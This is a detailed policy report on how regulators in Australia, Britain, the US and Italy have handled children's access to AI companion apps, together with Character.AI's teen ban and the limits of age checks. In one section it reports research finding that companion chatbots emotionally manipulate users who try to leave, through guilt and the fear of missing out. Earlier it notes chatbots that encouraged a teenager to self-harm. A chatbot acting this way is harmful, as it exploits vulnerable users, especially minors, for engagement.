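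The cases are also old, since all three children started using the app when it was rated 12+, before the company introduced its safeguards for minors and long before it closed open-ended chat to them. The cases are good evidence of how access worked in 2023, but they show little about whether newer limits work.

It is even harder to establish whether access caused the harm. Both boys declined soon after they began using Character.AI, and the chats their families saved include sexual content and, for J.F., encouragement to hurt himself, so the product plausibly contributed. But the parents reconstructed the timeline after finding the app, and a teenager may also turn to a companion because he is already unwell. Herbert and colleagues found higher companion use among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, which could be because companion use harms mental health or because children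 who are already unwell use companions more.

J.F.'s condition after his parents cut off his access is equally ambiguous. By December 2024 they no longer gave him any device that they knew could reach Character.AI. Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) reports that nine months later Jane Doe, a Texas mother whose account matches his, told senators her son was living under supervision at a treatment centre. The app may have done lasting damage, or it may have worsened an illness that had other causes. Finding out which would require comparing him with similar teenagers who never used a companion, and a lawsuit about one boy doesn't include that comparison.

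## What regulators found and what their enforcement changed

The families who sued Character.AI saw little of what the company had recorded about their children, but a regulator can demand answers from a company without a lawsuit. On 16 October 2025, the Australian regulator eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking how they had protected Australian children between July and September that year.

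The four companies had to describe their age checks, how they enforced their own terms, how many people worked on safety and which filters they ran on their AI models. None had robust age assurance, so filters were the main protection for any minor who gained access, and these differed greatly between companies.

| Company | Staff working on safety | Checks for pornographic content | What changed later |
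|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | On prompts and replies, with stricter filters for declared minors | Age checks for Australian users and no open-ended chat for minors, early 2026 |
| Chai | 6.5 | On some models | No free chat in Australia from 8 March 2026 |
| Chub AI | None | None on prompts or replies | Blocked Australian users from 1 October 2025 |
| Nomi | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | Missing for prompts on half its models | Promised further age assurance |

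Character.AI filtered sexual content in its adult version too, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 still had some protection. Chub AI relied on choosing models it thought were unlikely to produce adult content. A minor who gave a false birth date was therefore probably exposed to more sexual content on Chub AI than on Character.AI.

A platform can have a filter that doesn't work. In those three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography worldwide, while Nomi received none. Nomi is much smaller and had nobody dedicated to safety, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of what its users saw.

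### How far to believe the companies

eSafety didn't test any of the answers. The companies had to reply truthfully, but their admissions deserve more trust than their assurances. Chai had nothing to gain by telling a regulator that it took no action against under-age users. Chub AI's statement that it had "completely blocked" explicit companions for Australians from July 2025 is weaker evidence. It ran no checks on its models' replies, so it had no routine way of knowing what the remaining characters wrote.

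eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, yet Chai described a substitute model that provided "resources and de-escalation" in such cases. These published findings are hard to reconcile, though a few test conversations might have settled the matter.

eSafety published what each company did when it found an under-age user, but not how many it found, which would be the most useful number for judging the age limits. Three of the four companies said they permanently banned or suspended such users, but a company that rarely looks for minors will ban few of them.

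### What changed, and how much the notices explain

In its press release on the findings, eSafety welcomed the companies' later changes and described them as following the notices, but the dates make that sequence less clear.

Chub AI blocked Australia on 1 October 2025, 15 days before the notices went out, so the notices can't have caused the block. eSafety may still have prompted the decision, since it says Chub AI withdrew while the regulator was engaging with companies about child protection.

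*AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, the month of the Australian notices, when it was also facing American lawsuits. The notices probably explain little of that decision. Australian regulation more likely explains the age checks the company added for Australians in early 2026, because new legal requirements were about to take effect there.

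Chai made the change on 8 March 2026, the day before those requirements began. Australians can still download the app, but they have to pay to chat. Payment doesn't prove that a user is an adult. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he paid for Character.AI. A fee will probably deter minors who are only curious more than those already attached to a character.

None of this shows that fewer Australian minors use companions. In eSafety's survey, 0.4% of children had ever used Chub AI, which is about 8 respondents, or roughly 10,000 children nationwide. Even if they all lost access and gave up companions, a survey of that size couldn't reliably detect the drop. They might instead have moved to one of the many companions still available.

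Character.AI's changes could affect more children, since 5%, or about 125,000 nationwide, had used it. But eSafety doesn't say what type of check the company introduced or how many minors the check caught. To measure the effect, a regulator would need the number of active under-age accounts before and after the changes, an estimate of how many minors passed as adults, and a way to follow those who left.

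Unlike an age check, a geo-block like Chub AI's turns away everyone who appears to be in the blocked country, including adults. The company doesn't have to learn anyone's age, so it can't tell from the block how many minors it stopped.

### What Australia has required since March 2026

The notices were about expectations, which set out what the government wants services to do. The Age-Restricted Material Codes are enforceable. Industry groups drafted them, eSafety approved them, and they took effect for AI companions on 9 March 2026.

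Under the codes, a companion that can generate sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to it. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* adds that the check may come when the user logs in or only when the user tries to reach or generate the material. The check must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable. A company can instead comply by preventing its service from generating the material for anyone. A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

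An age check at login keeps minors out of the service, if it works. An age check at the point of access to restricted material blocks only that material, so minors can keep chatting. A filter that blocks the material for everyone needs no age check.

A company could therefore comply with the codes even if a 12-year-old spent every evening with a companion that says it loves her, as long as the conversation stayed within the content limits. The codes do little about emotional dependence, one of Common Sense Media's main reasons for wanting minors kept off companions altogether. The number of minors using companions is also a poor measure of compliance, because it could stay the same even if every company followed the codes.

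### Fifty products, a week before the deadline

Journalists did the widest check on how companies were preparing. For *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026), Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products a week before the deadline. It entered prompts asking for restricted content, read the products' terms and policies, and asked the companies for comment.

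Nine products had age assurance or had announced plans for it. Another 11 filtered restricted content for everyone or planned to block Australians. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps towards compliance. Companions did worse than the full group, as three-quarters had neither introduced nor planned any filter or age check. One-sixth had not published an email address for reporting suspected breaches, which the codes also require.

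The large services were generally better prepared. Reuters listed ChatGPT, Claude and Replika among those that had started to introduce age checks or blanket filters. But it found neither age checks nor text filters on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi said they planned to comply but gave no details. HammerAI said it would block Australians at first.

Counting products this way gives a service with a few hundred Australian users the same weight as ChatGPT. The share of users on unprepared services was probably well below 60%, because most of the biggest services had acted. But small services matter more than their size suggests, because a minor whom Character.AI turns away needs only one alternative without an age check, and Reuters found many.

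The count also mixes plans with working safeguards, and Reuters made it before anyone had to comply. Some of the 30 may have acted in the last week before the deadline, and some of the companies with plans may have missed it. The count is a good measure of how ready the market was on 2 March 2026, but not of how many services complied once the codes were in force. Repeating the review on the same 50 products would show how many did.

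### The first Australian enforcement case

eSafety's first enforcement action under the codes for systemic non-compliance came about two months after they took effect. It concerned a "nudify" service, which turns photos of real people into fake sexual images, and not a companion. The Argentina-based provider hadn't replied to the regulator's approaches. eSafety (2026) gave it 14 days to put protections in place, after which the regulator could seek penalties in court and order search engines to remove the site from their results.

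The power over search engines may matter more than the fine, because a small foreign company with no staff or assets in Australia can ignore a penalty more easily than a loss of search traffic. Before the codes took effect, eSafety told Reuters that it might also act against app stores and search engines that give access to noncompliant AI services.

A service's withdrawal may not last. In an earlier case, in late 2025, eSafety's action led three widely used nudify services to leave Australia. They have since relaunched under a new owner, this time with mandatory age checks. A count taken just after they left would have missed both their return and the new checks.

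Traffic to the service in the 2026 case had risen sharply over the previous six months, to nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The rise began at about the time the other three withdrew. Some of their users may have moved to it, but eSafety doesn't make that connection, and the service could have grown for other reasons. The visit count also doesn't show visitors' ages.

### The British standard, and the chatbots outside it

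Britain's Online Safety Act requires some services to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is under 18. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) gives four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Ofcom lists seven methods it considers capable of meeting the standard and rules out self-declaration.

Age prediction isn't on the list either. Ofcom has serious doubts about some age prediction systems on social media, and tells services to replace or supplement them unless there is reliable evidence that they are highly effective. A companion that relied only on a stated birth date and age prediction would therefore struggle to meet the standard, if the duty applied to it.

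Often it doesn't. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service where users share content, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it publishes pornographic images, video or audio. In practice, the position depends on how a companion is built:

- If users can share explicit pictures with one another and the company allows it, the company needs highly effective age assurance.
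- If the chatbot itself generates pornographic pictures for a single user, the company needs it too.
- If the chatbot searches the web but has no sharing and no pornography, the Act covers it as a search service, but search services have no duty to use highly effective age assurance.
- If the chatbot only exchanges text with one user and doesn't search, it appears to fall outside the Act. Ofcom's description of the pornography duty doesn't mention text, so this may be true even of explicit conversations.

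The last case describes a typical companion. CMS cites Replika as an app that the Act may not cover, because its users talk to an AI companion but not to each other.

The Act doesn't require services to set a minimum age, or to use highly effective checks to enforce one they choose to set. A companion service whose terms require users to be at least 18 can leave that rule unenforced without breaking the Act, provided it has none of the features that trigger the duty.

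Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Its findings show that companies can introduce checks quickly when the law requires it. But they cover pornography, social media and dating services, so they don't show how many companion services introduced checks.

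### The Joi.com investigation

Ofcom has opened at least one investigation into an AI companion service under the Act. The investigation, which began on 15 January 2026, concerns Novi Ltd, which runs Joi.com, where users chat with AI characters. Ofcom (2026) reported that Joi.com had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in Britain. These figures include adults, so they don't show how many minors used it.

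Ofcom suspects that the company did not have highly effective age assurance to keep children from pornographic content, and that it did not carry out and record an assessment of whether children were likely to use the service. The second duty matters because a company that skips the assessment can more easily claim that it didn't know it had young users.

Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026), lists the investigation as open and records no decision on whether the company broke the law. Before finding a breach, Ofcom would have to issue a provisional decision and consider the company's response. It could then require changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

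Even a decision against Novi might not help with one-to-one companions. Ofcom opened the case under the duties for services that host user-generated content, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026). A ruling would clarify what those services must do, but the provider of a text-only companion with no sharing features could still argue that the Act doesn't apply to it.

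Investigations like this one are also slow compared with how quickly companion apps appear. Ofcom could learn more about the wider market by testing products itself. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes research that uses fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds on social media and video services, and says the regulator is also studying AI chatbots. Test accounts on companion apps would be better evidence than a company's own description of what it offers a user whose stated age is 15, though they wouldn't show how many 15-year-olds state their real age.

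### Britain's two plans for chatbots

The British government has started to change the law in two ways, only one of which is about keeping minors out. Both changes are based on Acts that became law at the end of April 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

In June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) set out the government's plan to prevent under-18s from using chatbots that primarily offer sexualised content. Other chatbots would have to withhold from minors any features that enable sexually explicit conversation or role-play. The government also promised effective age assurance to enforce the rules.

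How many companions the plan affects will depend on its details. CMS reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, described chatbots that mainly offer "sexual or romantic role-play", a wider category than the sexualised content in the written plan. A chatbot that plays a devoted boyfriend but avoids explicit language might fit her description but not the written one. CMS also reports that critics are concerned the plan would miss general companion apps, where users can create their own characters and become emotionally dependent on them.

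According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), the government intended to put the first regulations in its wider child-safety package before Parliament by the end of 2026, with changes taking effect in spring 2027. Until regulations on chatbots are in force, the June plan doesn't require any AI companion to check ages.

The other plan would extend the Act's duties on illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide, to chatbots outside the Act. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on this plan, running from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027. Regulations are due later in 2027. They would give Ofcom power over many more one-to-one chatbots. But the duties would not cover legal content that is unsuitable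 for children, so by themselves they would not require providers to find out which users are under 18.

### American inquiries and state laws

The United States has no single regulator with eSafety's role. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, came closest in September 2025, when it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they enforce their age rules and how their chatbots affect children.

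Of the companies the FTC chose, only Character Technologies ran a service marketed mainly for companionship. The FTC's group therefore had far more users than eSafety's four companies, but it left out small services like Chub AI and Nomi, where eSafety found the weakest safeguards. The FTC issued its orders under its power to conduct studies. Such orders compel answers and can lead to a report or a later case, but they don't require anyone to check ages.

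State attorneys general can sue under consumer-protection law. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies in a letter that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Such a lawsuit can force one company to change, but it doesn't set a rule for its competitors.

State legislatures can set such rules, and California and New York have taken nearly opposite approaches to age. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies extra duties to users they know are minors. Companies must tell these users that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. The law doesn't require companies to find out who is a minor, so a company that doesn't ask users' ages knows of fewer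 minors and owes the extra duties to fewer people.

New York's 2026 law removes much of that advantage by accepting self-declared age only from users who say they are minors. That claim is more likely to be true than a claim to be an adult, because adults have little reason to lie about their age and teenagers often do.

The original text of the GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, went further than either state law. It would have required chatbot companies to verify every user's age, with a government document or another commercially reasonable method, and to bar minors from AI companions completely. Entering a birth date would not have counted as verification. Companies also could not have treated someone as an adult merely because a verified adult used the same device or internet connection. That provision was aimed at households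 like that of Maya, the invented 15-year-old with her mother's old phone.

The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Who has to check age | What counts as a check | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's codes | Chatbots that can produce restricted material, unless they filter it out for everyone | An accurate, robust, fair and reliable method | In force since 9 March 2026 |
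| UK Online Safety Act | Services that publish pornography, and user-sharing services that allow it or certain other harmful content | A highly effective method, not self-declaration | Child-protection duties in force since July 2025 |
| UK plan for chatbots | Sexualised chatbots, and others with sexually explicit features | "Effective age assurance" | Announced June 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Nobody; duties depend on knowing that a user is a minor | No method required | In force since 1 January 2026 |
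| New York's 2026 law | Most conversational AI systems | More than self-declaration for anyone treated as an adult | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act, original text | All chatbot companies | A government document or another commercially reasonable method | Introduced October 2025 |

An American teenager's access to the same AI companion could depend on which state they live in. From January 2027, a service that accepts every stated birth date without checking it would break New York's law, but California's SB 243 alone would not require the service to change its sign-up page.

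### Replika in Italy

Italy's case against Replika has run longer than any of these and is the only one to include a second review of the age check after the company changed it. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The app asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but had no way to verify their age. It didn't block users even when they said they were minors.

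The authority was enforcing European privacy law, so it could act years before any of the companion laws existed. Privacy law requires a valid legal basis for handling personal data. Luka relied on a contract with the user, but a child generally can't enter into that kind of contract. Because one-to-one text companions all handle personal data, privacy law covers them even where Britain's Online Safety Act may not.

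Luka later added an age check. In 2025, the authority fined the company €5 million and found that the new check was still deficient in several respects. If the authority had closed the case when Luka added the check, its intervention would have looked successful. Character.AI's new checks in Australia and Nomi's promised ones need the same follow-up, because eSafety has so far published only what the companies told it.

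## Where young users went after Character.AI closed its chats to them

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It immediately limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks before ending the chats by 25 November (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). The company said it was responding partly to regulators.

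Some heavy young users got a grace period of several weeks, during which they could talk for an hour a day to characters they already knew, according to Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. After the cut-off, minors could still reread their old conversations and generate images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

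To enforce the rule, the company had to find minors who had signed up as adults. It planned to run new and existing users through its own age prediction software, which used the type of characters they talked to, according to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The software also used information from linked accounts such as email, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company would also use outside services such as Persona, and might ask for a face check or government identification if the other methods weren't enough. A user's choice of characters is indirect evidence of age, since plenty of adults talk to cartoon heroes and a 17-year-old may like the same characters as a 19-year-old.

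### How many minors lost their chats

Character.AI estimated that about 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, or about 2 million, were under 18, and its chief executive said the share had fallen, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. But *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* describes the figure as the share of users who reported being under 18, so it would have left out minors who gave a false adult birth date. If a third of the minors had done so, the true number would have been about 3 million.

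A year later, state attorneys general gave a similar proportion, saying that 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). This probably isn't independent confirmation, because they would have had to rely on the company's own records. It also counts accounts, some of which may have been unused for years.

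Jones cites figures from Similarweb, a traffic-tracking company, showing that about 52% of Character.AI's American web visitors were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share. Similarweb doesn't publish a figure for under-18s. With so many users just above the age limit, minors posing as adults would have been hard to pick out.

### What teenagers had used the chats for

The ban ended a wide range of activities. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers describe their analysis of 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat platform. They followed the community from July 2024 to March 2025 and found that 59% of the young people whose posts they studied had created their own characters.

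The researchers found that teenagers used characters for three main purposes. The first was comfort, such as a pep talk from a comic-book character before a maths test. The second was creative work. One teenager wrote a three-book saga through conversations with characters, and another invented a troupe of travelling actors. The third was trying out identities or working through real relationships, sometimes with a character based on an annoying sister or a bad friend.

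Minors kept some creative features after the ban, but they could no longer create chatbots or talk to them, so a teenager halfway through writing a long story with a chatbot had to stop or continue without it. The researchers argue that the ban stopped this kind of experimentation and that companies should build better products for teenagers instead.

Their sample probably makes use of the service look more creative than it was, because people who join an official fan community are likely to be enthusiasts, and few teenagers would describe sexual role-play there. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues used more private data in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*. Monitoring software installed by parents had recorded what 3,363 American children typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The researchers grouped the messages each child sent to one app in one day. Sexual role-play appeared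 in 15% of these groups, romantic role-play in 8% and general role-play in 9%. All three were more common on companion and role-play apps than on general assistants, and sexual and romantic role-play were relatively more common among younger users.

A teenager's reason for using a companion probably affects what they do after losing it. Someone who wanted a writing partner could turn to an AI assistant, a game or a friend. A teenager attached to one character has no obvious substitute and may look hardest for another companion.

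### How young users reacted

In the days after the announcement, Harrison Dupré found very mixed reactions among self-described minors in Character.AI's Reddit community. Many were angry, and some blamed other teenagers for misusing the chatbots. One said they spent 13 hours a day on the service, thought it had damaged their social skills and still felt they needed it. Several welcomed the ban because they had tried to quit Character.AI and couldn't.

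Adults were unhappy too. A self-described 20-year-old refused to give identification to a chatbot site and said they would stop using it, so some of the users who left Character.AI were adults avoiding the check.

The Tech Justice Law Project had helped bring the first of the families' lawsuits. Its director, Meetali Jain, said Character.AI had not addressed the possible psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

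In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) of Drexel University studied that kind of attachment on a larger scale. They analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, probably by teenagers, about companions and other chatbots. They paraphrased the examples in their paper to protect the people who wrote the posts.

Some users felt the loss of a companion as a death or a breakup. One described a character as dead after a software update changed its personality. Another woke to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. Neither case involved an age limit, but both suggest how a ban could affect the most attached users.

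The posts about age restrictions were more moderate than these examples might suggest. Some users wanted sensible limits for younger people and a block on sexual material, but objected to losing comfort and creative writing too. One said the app had helped them manage their mental health and was now closed to them because they were a minor. Another post described leaving a platform for fear of hacking or being identified, after it put the user in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face.

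One user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another thought they could recreate a character on a different service but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion. A count of new accounts on other services may therefore overstate how many users switched for good, because some will find the replacement disappointing and give up.

### What the Drexel study can show

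Namvarpour and colleagues collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and narrowed them down by keyword. They did not know the posters' ages, so they had a language model judge whether someone aged 13 to 17 had probably written each remaining post. A stated age counted as strong evidence, mentions of school or parents as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence.

The researchers tested the model on 1,000 posts. Its precision was 0.954, meaning that about 95 of every 100 posts it labelled as teenage were labelled correctly. Its recall was 0.740, meaning that it found 74 of every 100 posts that should have been labelled as teenage.

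Both figures measure how well the model's labels matched reference labels, not the posters' real ages. Both the model and whoever labelled the test posts could mistake a 22-year-old who wrote convincingly about homework for a minor. The scores also may not apply to the final collection. They imply that the model flagged about 24% of the test posts, but it flagged 66% of the posts it screened for the study, so the two sets were probably quite different.

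The missed posts are a larger problem for research on age limits, because teenagers who pose as adults have reason not to mention school or parents. The collection may therefore leave out many of the users who were getting around a limit.

The study also can't show how common distress was, and the researchers say their results are not an estimate of prevalence. They searched for words associated with attachment and overuse, and told the model to favour quotations about dependence and distress. Only 401 posts fell under the theme that included reactions to restrictions, and that theme also covered teenagers' vulnerability more generally.

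### The developers who recruited displaced users

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) gives more direct evidence that users moved. The Bureau, a British non-profit newsroom, reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four developers. It found that, after the ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small developers tried to recruit them there and on Discord.

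A Canadian founder who launched his service in January 2026 said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI. He described his core users as "16 to 25, give or take". A developer in Paris kept a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promotion. Another, in London, said he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers. His users seemed to be on the younger side, but his platform collected no data on their ages.

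Many of the platforms did not require verifiable proof of age, and often users only had to tick a box. A developer in Romania said stronger age verification would only drive users away, though he had raised his app's stated minimum age from 13 to 16.

Minors who moved could end up on a worse service. The Paris and London developers could read users' private conversations, although the Paris service told users that it encrypted them. The Bureau also found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm. Character.AI had failures too, but by 2025 it ran stricter filters for users who said they were minors. How much these moves offset the benefit of a ban depends on how many minors stop using companions altogether.

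These interviews make it very likely that some minors moved, but they don't show how many. If the Canadian founder's users were spread evenly across ages 16 to 25, only a fifth would be under 18. The London developer doesn't say when his users arrived, so some may have come before the ban.

The services were also small compared with Character.AI. The London developer's platform had 100,000 users, and the Paris one had nearly 400. Even if all 100,000 had been minors displaced by the ban, they would have been only about 5% of the 2 million minors Character.AI estimated it had. Most of the other 95% must have gone to larger companion services or AI assistants, stayed on Character.AI by passing as adults, or stopped.

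### Messages that pull users back

Companion services can make it hard for minors to stop, whether they are trying to leave the old service or have only briefly tried a new one. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes research by Harvard Business School professor Julian De Freitas, who analysed 1,200 goodbye exchanges on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI and Chai. In 37.4% of the replies, the chatbot used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that they were about to miss something, or writing as if they couldn't leave.

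A follow-up study found that these tactics increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, though the typical effect was smaller. A few more messages after a goodbye may not lead to more use over the following month. But the finding fits some users' Reddit posts. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase one post by a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real.

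One of the small developers had automated the same idea. His system emailed users who had been inactive for several days, mentioning their last conversation and saying the character missed them. A teenager who signed up out of curiosity after the ban could get such an email a week later.

A company that closes its chats to minors also ends these messages for the users it identifies as minors. That could help teenagers who wanted to quit but couldn't, such as those on Reddit who welcomed the ban. The benefit lasts only if they don't switch to another companion.

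### Why existing data cannot measure the move

Several sources record what people do with AI companions, but each lacks something needed to measure diversion.

| Data | What it shows | Why it can't measure diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic to Character.AI, from Jones | About 184 million visits a month worldwide around the time of the ban | No figures for under-18s, and no record of where visitors went next |
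| British traffic to 110 companion sites, from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 46 to 91 million visits a month | No split by age |
| Children's typing on their own devices, from Maheux and colleagues | Use of 88 AI apps by children whose parents gave their birth year | Ended in September 2025, before the ban |
| Australian survey, from eSafety | 4% of 10- to 17-year-olds had used a companion in the past four weeks, in early 2026 | No earlier survey to compare it with |

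Visits are also a poor measure of the number of people. Similarweb estimated that Character.AI's American visitors averaged 26 visits a month. At that rate, the British total would represent about 1.8 to 3.5 million people. That range includes adults, and anyone who used two sites would be counted twice.

App download counts have similar weaknesses. They show interest in an app but not users' ages, and they exclude companions that run as websites, as many of the new small ones do.

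The companies' own records won't show where these users went either. A 15-year-old who leaves Character.AI and gives another company a false birth date appears in that company's data as a new adult user. If every minor who left did this, competitors could truthfully report gaining no users who said they were under 18.

To measure how many young users moved to other services, researchers would need to follow the same children from before the announcement until several months after the cut-off. They would need to get each child's age from a parent, school or document. They would also need records of the child's use of apps, websites and AI assistants on every device. Otherwise a teenager who moved from a phone app to a website on a laptop would look like one who had stopped.

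A comparison group would also help estimate how many minors took up another companion because of the ban. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 minors who used Character.AI in September 2025 had taken up another companion by January. If 10% of the platform's 18- and 19-year-old users did the same, about 100 of the 300 minors might have done so without a ban, and 200 would be a better estimate of the ban's effect. The comparison would still be imperfect, because some young adults also left to avoid proving their age.

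Monitoring data like that of Maheux and colleagues comes closest to meeting these requirements. Most of the children used only one or two AI apps, so a new companion appearing on a child's phone in December 2025 would stand out. Aura, the software company, already has such records on a larger scale and has announced a related study of more than 6,400 American children aged 4 to 17 (Aura, 2026).

The typing data covers only apps on monitored phones and tablets, so it misses websites and other devices. It also looks the same whether a child stopped chatting or switched off the monitored keyboard. Children whose parents pay for monitoring may be less able to move to another companion, or more practised at hiding it, than other children. Still, extending the data to the spring of 2026 would give a much better estimate than total traffic does.

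### Bankruptcy and the records of minors

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban, to sell itself under court supervision. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would stay open for now but would close if no suitable buyer came forward.

Character.AI said in its bankruptcy filings that legal costs contributed to its failure but that the business was unsustainable even without them, as Koebler reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). The filings don't support blaming the bankruptcy simply on the loss of teenage users, so other companies can't conclude from this case that excluding minors would ruin them.

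The sale soon became a dispute about children's data. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, made the first bid, offering $10 million for the app and its user data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer and that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale. The judge let the bid go forward on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The company then identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

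The same bidder won the auction in early December with an offer worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. The court must approve both deals. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the deals are expected to close around the end of the month.

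Character.AI says the buyer will keep the platform running and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That promise can cover only the minors the company has identified. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 at sign-up and got past the age prediction software has an adult account, so the buyer would receive that child's conversations along with those of adult users.

The excluded accounts are also probably the best record of the ban's effects. They could show how many minors tried to log back in, how many challenged the company's estimate of their age, and perhaps how many returned under a new birth date. In its announcement, the company didn't say whether it will keep or delete the accounts. Deleting them would protect the privacy of children who confided in a chatbot, but it would make it much harder to count how many came back.

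## How accurately age checks separate minors from adults

Character.AI could close its chats only to users it recognised as minors, so its ban depended on how well its age checks worked. A check can miss a minor or wrongly restrict an adult, and a company can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A claim that a system is "95% accurate" therefore means little unless the company also says how many of the errors are missed minors and how many are wrongly restricted adults.

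### From a document, a face or an account to a decision

A document check starts with a photo or digital version of a passport or driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery and calculates the holder's age from the birth date. A more careful check also uses face recognition to compare a selfie with the photo on the document. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes face recognition from age estimation, which needs only one picture and doesn't identify the person.

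A genuine document gives an exact birth date, so a document check can identify a minor aged 17 years and 11 months as easily as a 12-year-old. The check fails when someone uses another person's document, the software accepts a forgery, or an adult has no document to show. If the software rejects an adult's licence, they may be able to use a passport instead, but an adult with neither document needs a different method.

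*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes four stages. One program finds the face in the picture, and another checks that a living person is in front of the camera. A model trained on faces of known ages then estimates the person's age, and a rule turns that estimate into a decision. The service can delete the picture as soon as it has the estimate.

Because the estimates are imprecise, services often set a "challenge age" above the legal limit. Rijo reports that 25 has become standard where the limit is 18. Anyone the software estimates to be under 25 has to prove their age with a stronger method, such as a document, a credit card or a check with their mobile phone operator. A 20-year-old who fails the face check may still get in, but has to hand over more information.

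Age-prediction software is trained to link patterns of use to ages. It estimates how likely it is that an account's user is under 18 and compares the result with a cut-off. This takes time, because a new account has almost no history. If the software was trained on stated birth dates, some of the users labelled as adults were minors who had lied. Age prediction doesn't require a selfie or document at first, but an adult misclassified as a minor typically submits one to appeal.

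### A worked example near the threshold

If a face-scanning system is right on average and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years, about two-thirds of its estimates are within 3 years of the person's real age.

A 16-year-old passes a threshold of 18 if the age estimate is at least 2 years too high, which happens about 25% of the time. With a threshold of 21, the estimate has to be at least 5 years too high, and only about 5% of 16-year-olds pass. But the higher threshold also stops about 75% of 19-year-olds, up from 37% at 18.

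| Real age | Pass at a threshold of 18 | Pass at 21 | Pass at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 19 | 63% | 25% | 2% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

In this example, a threshold of 25 lets almost no minors through, but it sends nearly every 19-year-old and half of all 25-year-olds to a second check. Lowering the threshold would send fewer adults to a second check but let more minors through. Reducing both errors would take a better algorithm, which would narrow the range of ages where errors are common.

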